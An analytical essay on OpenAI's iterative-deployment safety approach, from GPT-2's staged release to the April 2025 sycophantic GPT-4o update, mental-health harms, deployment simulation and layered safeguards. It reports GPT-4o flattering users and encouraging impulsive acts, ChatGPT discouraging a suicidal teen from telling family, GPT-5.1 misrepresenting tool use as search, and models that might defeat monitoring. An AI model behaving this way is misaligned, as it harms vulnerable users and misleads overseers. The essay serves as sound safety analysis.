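Most of the 2019 critics thought OpenAI was being too careful, or was pretending to be. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, described a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that a few journalists had been able to use the full model before the research came out, and quoted the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The researcher Matt Gardner wrote, in posts reproduced by The Next Web, that he knew of no researchers who had seen the full model.

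On the day of the announcement, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave his reasons in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. He compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company that tells the press its mower leaks a little oil. No ordinary company would do this, but he hoped it would lead to a better discussion of the risks.

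Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, told VentureBeat that the policy would hurt students and researchers with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the model. She was largely right about copying, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It had expected the policy to limit who could replicate the model at first and give people time to discuss the implications, but not to prevent replication.

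In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) argued that society can protect itself from destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, only by restricting them, but that deceptive technologies, such as Photoshop, lose most of their power once everyone knows what they can do. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang considered GPT-2 a deceptive technology and wanted OpenAI to release it so that the public would learn to be skeptical.

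This is close to OpenAI's later argument that deployment gives society time to adapt. Zhang accepted a short delay for dangerous deceptive technologies, as long as OpenAI committed to a date. OpenAI took nine months and made the last step depend on what it found, so their positions were not very far apart. However, while knowing that text can be fake makes readers more careful, it does not tell them which text is fake.

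People who worked on AI policy mostly approved. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, they appreciated an early attempt to set norms for publishing research that others could misuse, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky.

### The March 2025 statement

Six years later, OpenAI set out five principles for its work on safety:

- **Embracing uncertainty.** OpenAI learns about safety from measurement and iterative deployment, and does not rely on theory alone.
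- **Defense in depth.** It stacks safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.
- **Methods that scale.** It looks for alignment techniques that work better as models become more capable. For example, it has used AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws in a model's answers. OpenAI believes that such methods can help align superintelligence, but says this is "not yet proven".
- **Human control.** It trains models on published rules for their behavior, and wants people to be able to intervene in and shut down AI systems, including ones that can copy themselves.
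- **Community effort.** It publishes safety research, funds work by others, supports government testing and makes voluntary commitments.

These five principles are more useful as a guide to OpenAI's research than to its release decisions. They are not enough to predict whether the company would release a given model. OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for that.

The first principle assumes that progress is continuous. If each system resembles the one before, a developer that holds a model back learns less that would help make the next one safe. OpenAI therefore writes that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

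OpenAI added two reservations. It is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will keep producing well-behaved models without extra work. It also expects that some future models may carry unacceptable risks even given their benefits. In those cases, OpenAI said, it might test a model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release only tools the model had developed.

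The second reservation is a major one because it means that even in a continuous world, wide deployment may at some point conflict with safety. Restricting a model to a few trusted users also limits what the developer can learn from its release and gives the public less chance to adapt. OpenAI did not say what finding would lead it to impose such limits.

### Did OpenAI hold GPT-2 back because it expected a leap?

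Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and went on to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025) quotes him as saying that "none" of the GPT-2 decision rested on a discontinuous view of AGI. He said that OpenAI's incremental release of the model, with lessons shared at each step, was fully consistent with what the company now calls iterative deployment.

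The 2019 documents support Brundage. The February announcement gives misuse as the reason for withholding the model and does not mention a leap to AGI. In a podcast interview that day, Brundage criticized "overly confident views" that AI is no big deal until it suddenly is one, and said the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". So at least one person behind the GPT-2 decision already held the view that OpenAI later presented as a correction to that decision.

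On balance, OpenAI's explanation of its own decision looks wrong, though it has some support. In 2019 the company said GPT-2 might be "the early beginnings" of safety concerns that it expected to grow, and it hoped the release would be a useful test case for developers of more powerful models. So it was partly practicing, as it said in 2025, and Brundage cannot speak for everyone who worked there. But practicing on a weak model also makes sense if danger grows gradually.

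OpenAI also seems to have softened the passage soon after publishing it. Brundage and other early readers quoted a version in which the company had treated GPT-2 with "disproportionate" caution. The current version replaces "disproportionate" with "outsized" and adds that OpenAI "initially" didn't release the model.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He accepted that releasing GPT-2 at once would probably have been fine. But OpenAI didn't know that in February 2019, and he asked what evidence there was then that it was being too cautious. If a company treats every harm that doesn't occur as proof that it was too careful, it will come to demand overwhelming evidence of danger before it delays anything. Brundage called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

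OpenAI's statement also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, which conflicts with reading it as a demand for overwhelming evidence. But the only past release decision it describes as misjudged is the one on GPT-2, which it considers overcautious, and it gives no example of releasing something too early. Fortune (2025) reported that the next month OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade people or produce propaganda, which is close to the danger it had feared from GPT-2.

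A 2024 essay by Clark lends some support to OpenAI's side. In the essay, which *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes at length, he wrote that people who forecast AI risks are often right about what will happen but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how badly. By then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20. This poor forecasting record is a good reason to watch what people do with a model instead of trusting predictions, but it also means that a developer cannot be sure which release will be the first to do serious harm.

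### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

In its strongest form, OpenAI's case depends only on a series of releases giving more warning than the alternatives, even if AI progress brings surprises. A developer that keeps its models secret can't learn from how outsiders misuse them, and the GPT-2 replications suggest that others may catch up within months. A weaker model can also sometimes be a good guide to a stronger one. Anyone who had seen the 774-million-parameter model's credibility score could have guessed the full model's score fairly closely.

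Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned whether OpenAI's releases are close enough together for iterative deployment to work well. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that the approach works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes between them. He said some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from their predecessors, and he was not convinced that each would have much the same impact as the last.

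OpenAI could respond by making its steps smaller, but a small step in a model's general ability can still be a large step in one dangerous ability. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 actions in a row and fails if any action fails, and each action has the same independent chance of success. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then the chance for a single action raised to the 50th power.

| Model | Success on one action | Success on the whole attack |
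|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,400 |
| Second | 90% | 0.5%, or about 1 in 190 |
| Third | 95% | 8%, or about 1 in 13 |
| Fourth | 99% | 61%, or about 3 in 5 |

The success rate on a single action rises by five points, then five, then four. The last increase is the smallest, but it turns an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. If the developer had judged the first two models' danger by watching for successful attacks, it might well have seen none.

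Averaging can also hide a jump. If a model's score on one dangerous task rises from 5% to 85% while its scores on 99 other tests stay the same, its average rises by less than one point.

A developer that measured the individual actions could have seen the change coming. The curve is also less steep when attackers can recover from mistakes, as real ones often can. The example therefore doesn't refute the continuous view, but it does show that a developer has to know which ability to measure, and for a new kind of harm it may not know until later. OpenAI itself attributed its 2026 change of position on the California bills to a recent jump in capabilities.

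In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for current models, given proper precautions. He disagrees about what he calls phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the new threats. He considers GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 to be among several plausible jumps of this kind so far. He most fears a future one in which a model becomes able to defeat the methods that kept earlier models safe. The same ability would make the model more dangerous, so the safeguards might fail when failure would do the most harm.

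Mowshowitz used GPT-2 to make a different point from OpenAI's. Nobody knew in February 2019 what the full model would do in public. It turned out to do little, but he argued that the purpose of iterative deployment is to test guesses about a model's effects while the developer can still turn it off. He is right about the purpose but too generous about GPT-2, which OpenAI could not turn off once people had downloaded it. Mowshowitz himself wrote that a developer can deploy far more aggressively when it keeps a model closed, because it has better options if something goes wrong. He also thought that iterative deployment could be great only if the developer used it partly to work out when to stop.

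Mowshowitz also pointed out that ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI. Alexander's worry that popular chatbots bring dangerous systems closer therefore applies even if AI progress is perfectly continuous, and OpenAI does not address it in its argument about deployment and safety.

Others doubted OpenAI's motives. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told Nolan that the statement felt like "marketing" and was an excuse to release systems without first testing them properly in isolation. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* made the milder point that the new view fits the company's commercial strategy. Marcus's criticism about testing was unfair, since OpenAI commits to evaluating models before release, and the company's view could be correct even if it serves its commercial interests.

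Mowshowitz believed that OpenAI deploys its models mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case for doing so is currently sound but "essentially a coincidence". If he is right, OpenAI would still have business reasons to release models after the safety case no longer held, and it would need a separate way to notice that change.

### Which lessons carried over from GPT-2

Of the work in the 2019 record, OpenAI's research on detecting synthetic text comes closest to directly testing condition 1. Solaiman and colleagues trained programs to distinguish GPT-2's writing from people's, then tested each program on text from every size of the model, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

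A detector trained on the smallest model's text was right 99.2% of the time on other text from that model. Its accuracy fell to 85.0% on the largest model's text, and to 50.2%, about the same as guessing, when that text was also generated with a different setting for choosing words. Detectors trained on the largest model's text also worked well on text from the smaller models.

Someone who had studied only the smallest model would have been badly prepared for the full one, even though OpenAI built both in the same way. OpenAI addressed this by publishing samples from all four models in May, six months before it released the largest. Publishing samples is a sensible way to help people prepare for a more capable system, but it works only if the developer has already built the system and the samples are harmless, as a page of GPT-2's prose was.

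In November, OpenAI expected people to be more likely to misuse text generators whose output was more reliable and coherent. People had mostly not misused GPT-2, perhaps because it was not yet good enough to be worth misusing, so the finding on misuse might not apply to its better successors.

OpenAI's release practices for GPT-2 stayed useful longer than its measurements of the models. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release and sharing models with outside partners to be useful for later systems, although they also expected new problems. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in stages in 2022, and it still has outside organizations test its models before release. But the four GPT-2 models differed mainly in size, whereas by March 2025 OpenAI was describing its reasoning models as a "new paradigm". In the same statement, it warned that lessons from earlier models might not settle how to make a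 new paradigm safe.

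## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and learning from public use

Condition 2 is that somebody notices the failure, because otherwise its lesson can't carry over to the next system. Release can reveal failures that laboratory tests miss, as OpenAI argued in its April 2023 statement, *Our approach to AI safety*.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one of every 100,000 conversations, and its developer tests it in 10,000 conversations chosen at random. The chance that the fault never appears in testing is 0.99999 raised to the 10,000th power, or about 90%. After release, the same fault would appear about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations.

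| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 random tests | Expected appearances in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10 |

The developer would need about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 fault. Testers who know what they are looking for can find it with far fewer tests by choosing the conversations most likely to go wrong, but they cannot do this for a fault nobody has imagined.

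But a fault can appear 1,000 times without anyone at the company finding out, because the people it affects may not recognize it or may have no reason to report it. In 2025, the public noticed one GPT-4o failure within days, while OpenAI took months to measure another, though neither was especially rare.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024 and was its default model in April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of what went wrong.

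The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

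For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. The new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

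The ratings were themselves something OpenAI had learned from public use. In this case, feedback from one release helped make the next one worse.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone:

- **Offline evaluations**, which are tests on prepared sets of questions, generally gave good results. None of those that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
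- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with other people's. These users seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some said that it felt slightly off.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the winning candidate for the update HH. People in A/B tests preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly.

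The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk for some time. But the employees' version makes the decision to release look considerably worse.

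OpenAI had to choose between good test results and its experts' impressions. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and it later called this "the wrong call".

The case is weak evidence for the claim about the limits of laboratory testing, because OpenAI had not reached those limits. A few people inside the company had sensed the problem before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own published rules for its models discouraged the behavior. OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy better and give more weight to its testers' judgment, and it could have done both without releasing anything.

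After the full release, people could compare answers and see that ChatGPT was praising everyone, which the A/B tests had missed. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. An A/B tester sees only their own conversations and may be pleased to hear that their idea is brilliant.

### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own servers. It could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing the model's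 weights, because anyone could keep a copy.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of users to a version from late March that employees called GG, which was less sycophantic than the version it replaced but had the same fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explained that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

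In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase.

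Iterative deployment worked here roughly as OpenAI describes it. The company learned something specific from a release and changed a rule for later ones. The blocking rule is a more usable stopping condition than those in the February 2023 statement because it specifies both the kind of finding and the decision it affects. OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubts would have to be to block a release, or who would settle a disagreement like the one over HH.

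### The harm that took longer to show

In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

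The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Raine's conversations about suicide began before the April update, so the update's sycophancy cannot fully explain his case.

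OpenAI wrote in May that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Some of its staff had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020, users of Replika, an app for creating AI companions that ran on OpenAI's technology, were becoming dependent on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

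OpenAI had also started to study the problem. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation alone does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it gave the company a reason to examine its heaviest users more closely before the spring of 2025.

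OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of the scale in October 2025. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even small percentages represented many people. The last column shows how much less often clinicians judged answers undesirable from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations of each kind.

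| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

Some people appear in more than one row. To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations and of good and bad answers, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use.

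OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially, partly because rare conditions are hard to count. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a detector might catch all of them but also wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 100 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. A detector can also miss cases, so the true figures could be higher or lower than the estimates. Clinicians judging whether an answer was desirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

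A more basic limit is that OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare these people with similar people who used a different model or none.

OpenAI had not seen the scale of the problem because it had not been looking for it. The estimates show that the problem was common enough to find. OpenAI found signs of possible psychosis or mania in about one message in 10,000, and explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in about one in 2,000. A random sample of 10,000 messages would very probably have included several with signs of suicidal thoughts.

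OpenAI's reported improvements also depend on who grades the answers. In an automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. That cut failures by almost 90%, whereas the clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o. The baselines differ, and the conversations may too. But outside experts considered even the August model safer than GPT-4o, so the clinicians' comparison should have shown the larger improvement. OpenAI's automated graders may have been less strict.

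Even so, the update led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. A team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but that GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI has since worked on recognizing risks of self-harm and violence that become clear only over time, which it calls a difficult, long-term challenge.

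About seven months passed between the emails to Altman and the new tests. In October, the month OpenAI announced the tests, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had learned to test for flattery but was still trying to increase daily use, and HH had done well in the A/B tests partly because people came back to it every day.

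### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a way to learn more from past releases before making the next one. The method starts with real conversations between users and an older model. OpenAI removes identifying details and the older model's last reply, then has the new model write a replacement. Another model grades the new replies for known kinds of bad behavior, such as lying about the use of a tool, and a separate automated audit looks for kinds not yet known. After release, OpenAI checks its predictions by measuring the same behaviors in real use.

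In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Their estimates of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 replies, they might have predicted 15 or about 7. They also tested whether their method could tell if a behavior would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which used conversations picked because earlier models had handled them badly, were right in 7 of 13.

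The method did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that every rate for GPT-5.4 would be the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 behaviors but no more accurate overall. It was more useful for the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed most, predicting 8 of them more closely than the baseline did.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this "calculator hacking" before release. They then predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times in every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix.

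Models also rarely recognize real conversations as tests, so they have less reason to behave unusually well. The method gives OpenAI a better argument for iterative deployment than the sycophancy case does, because the company could not have built these tests without earlier releases. From each release, OpenAI collects requests that its staff might never have thought of and can use them to test the next model.

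The method can still miss rare faults. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurred once in 10 million. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will ask of a model with new abilities. Williams and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after such a jump in ability.

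The simulation could have caught GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, since the behavior was common enough to appear in a small sample, but only if OpenAI had a grader that looked for sycophancy or an audit that recognized it as a fault. Slower harm would have been harder to find. The simulation generates only one new reply per conversation, so it cannot show what happens to a person who receives flattering replies for weeks.

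OpenAI has also tried searching for failures that users do not report. It uses models to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, then to check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. But a person who enjoys flattery or becomes convinced of their own genius may seem happier as the conversation goes on, so this search could easily miss people like those who wrote to Altman.

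Outsiders have less to work with because OpenAI keeps its users' conversations private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined whether independent researchers could use public conversations instead in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average estimate was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. This is accurate enough for a rough outside check, but for now OpenAI is much better placed than anyone else to see how its models fail.

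### Who bore the cost

OpenAI gained most of the knowledge from these failures, while users and their families suffered most of the harm. In 2026, several states sued to hold the company responsible for that harm.

Florida sued first, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about ChatGPT's safety and improved the product "at the Expense of Users". It describes sycophancy as a deliberate feature that drew people into longer conversations, which gave OpenAI more training data and sold more subscriptions. In September, the state asked a court to stop the company from developing its models, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

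The available evidence does not support very well the claim that OpenAI made HH flattering on purpose. OpenAI had published rules against sycophancy, and it withdrew HH within days. But it had chosen HH partly because people came back to it more often, and a company that selects models this way can end up with a flattering one without intending to.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states say these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. Courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

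OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune noted that all the states' allegations may concern events before then. If so, the suits would be about what OpenAI did while it was still learning. But Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

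OpenAI's slow progress on age checks is also hard to defend. In April 2023, the company required users to be at least 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, and said it was looking into ways to verify age. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI planned to introduce age verification that December. In June 2026, Florida alleged that the free version still had no age verification.

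Courts hearing private lawsuits may decide who pays for harm from faults that are discovered only through public use. In three cases over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts widely accept such arguments, OpenAI will keep much of the benefit of learning from public use while the people it injures bear more of the cost.

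### The consent objection

Seven weeks before the GPT-4o update, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry could get away with it. He worried that gradual releases would expose people to harmful behavior before the company had dealt with it.

OpenAI's best reply is that every developer of a widely used product learns from the public to some extent. Drug companies test medicines on a limited number of people, and regulators watch for rarer side effects after the medicines go on sale. No practical amount of testing would find every fault in a chatbot either, and withholding it would deny its benefits to everyone, including people it helps through a crisis. On this view, a company behaves responsibly if it tests for foreseeable problems,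 watches closely after release and acts quickly on what it finds.

This is a good defense of learning from use in general, and Chaudhry was wrong to suggest that only AI companies do it, but it does little to justify what OpenAI did in the spring of 2025. The company overrode its own testers' doubts about HH, and it was not watching for psychological harm that some of its staff had foreseen years earlier. "Reckless" seems a fair word, especially for the second failure. Drug companies must also get consent from trial participants, and they need a regulator's approval before selling to everyone else.

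Few ChatGPT users could have given informed consent to the April update. Altman mentioned it on X, but OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had not explained enough about the changes. People who choose to use a chatbot accept some risk, but their families and anyone a user goes on to attack have not agreed to it.

In April 2023, OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops. Thumbs-up ratings gave users some say in the GPT-4o update, but users did not know that OpenAI would use those ratings to train a model that flattered them. The alpha phase that OpenAI proposed afterward comes closer to consent because people volunteer for it, though the company promised it only for some releases.

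## Layered safeguards and the release of ChatGPT agent

Condition 3 is that failures are survivable. OpenAI could not reverse an epidemic started by someone who used its model to make a pathogen, the way it reversed most of the damage from the flattering GPT-4o update in a few days. For dangers on this scale, it tries to stack enough safeguards that a fault in one does no harm by itself, rather than planning to find its mistakes by making them in public. If this works, the company can still learn from the fault, because it sees a safeguard fail without a catastrophe.

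### Defense in depth

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI called this principle defense in depth and said it came from fields such as aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. An airliner can fly on one engine if the other fails. Nuclear plant operators try to keep the reactor running normally, but they also watch for faults and prepare for emergencies. OpenAI thinks no single method is likely to make AI safe, so it combines several so that all of them would have to fail before an accident could happen. It trains its models to behave well and resist manipulation, monitors them after release, searches public sources for signs of abuse, and protects its own computer systems.

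Several imperfect safeguards can together catch far more dangerous requests than any one of them alone. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely, all three miss the same request in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or 0.1%.

But safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Contaminated fuel can stop both of an airliner's engines. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause defeats all three safeguards, and that each still misses 10% of cases overall. If *q* is the chance that one safeguard misses in the other 95% of cases, then

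0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.053.

The chance that all three miss is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

That is 50 times the earlier figure, although each safeguard performs exactly as well as before when tested alone. Adding more safeguards barely helps, because the shared cause defeats the new ones too.

| Cases in which a shared cause defeats every safeguard | Joint miss rate, three safeguards | Joint miss rate, ten safeguards |
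|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai make this point using the two extreme cases with ten safeguards. If the safeguards always fail together, they write, defense in depth "provides no additional protection at all".

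The comparison with aviation also makes AI safeguards look a little better than they are. Aircraft engineers mostly deal with accidents, whereas a person who wants dangerous help from a chatbot will search for cases where every safeguard fails and reuse any they find. Safeguards that rarely miss on a random sample of requests may therefore do little to stop a determined person. OpenAI is right to test its safeguards together as well as separately, because only a joint test can reveal a shared weakness.

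### The rules of the Preparedness Framework

The second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out when OpenAI must have such safeguards. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable and severe, goes beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and would cause harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Condition 3 is most likely to fail for dangers that meet the last requirement. OpenAI currently tracks three kinds of ability under these criteria.

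| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
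| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

High means a large increase in a danger that already exists, and Critical means a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. At High, OpenAI must protect the model against theft for all three abilities. For biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. Only cybersecurity requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, because a model that could get around monitoring might prevent OpenAI from tracking any other risk.

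At Critical, the rule is the same for all three abilities: OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The framework also specifies who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision. This process is much more specific than anything in the general statements, but it leaves the initial decision with the person who is also responsible for the company's revenue.

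The weak point is the standard that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, because OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. A reader cannot tell from the framework whether a joint miss rate of 0.1% or 5% would pass. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards give almost no indication of how sure the company must be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He is right that OpenAI could follow the framework and still accept a great deal of risk, but he overstates the point slightly, because the framework does commit the company to assessing its safeguards and publishing information about them.

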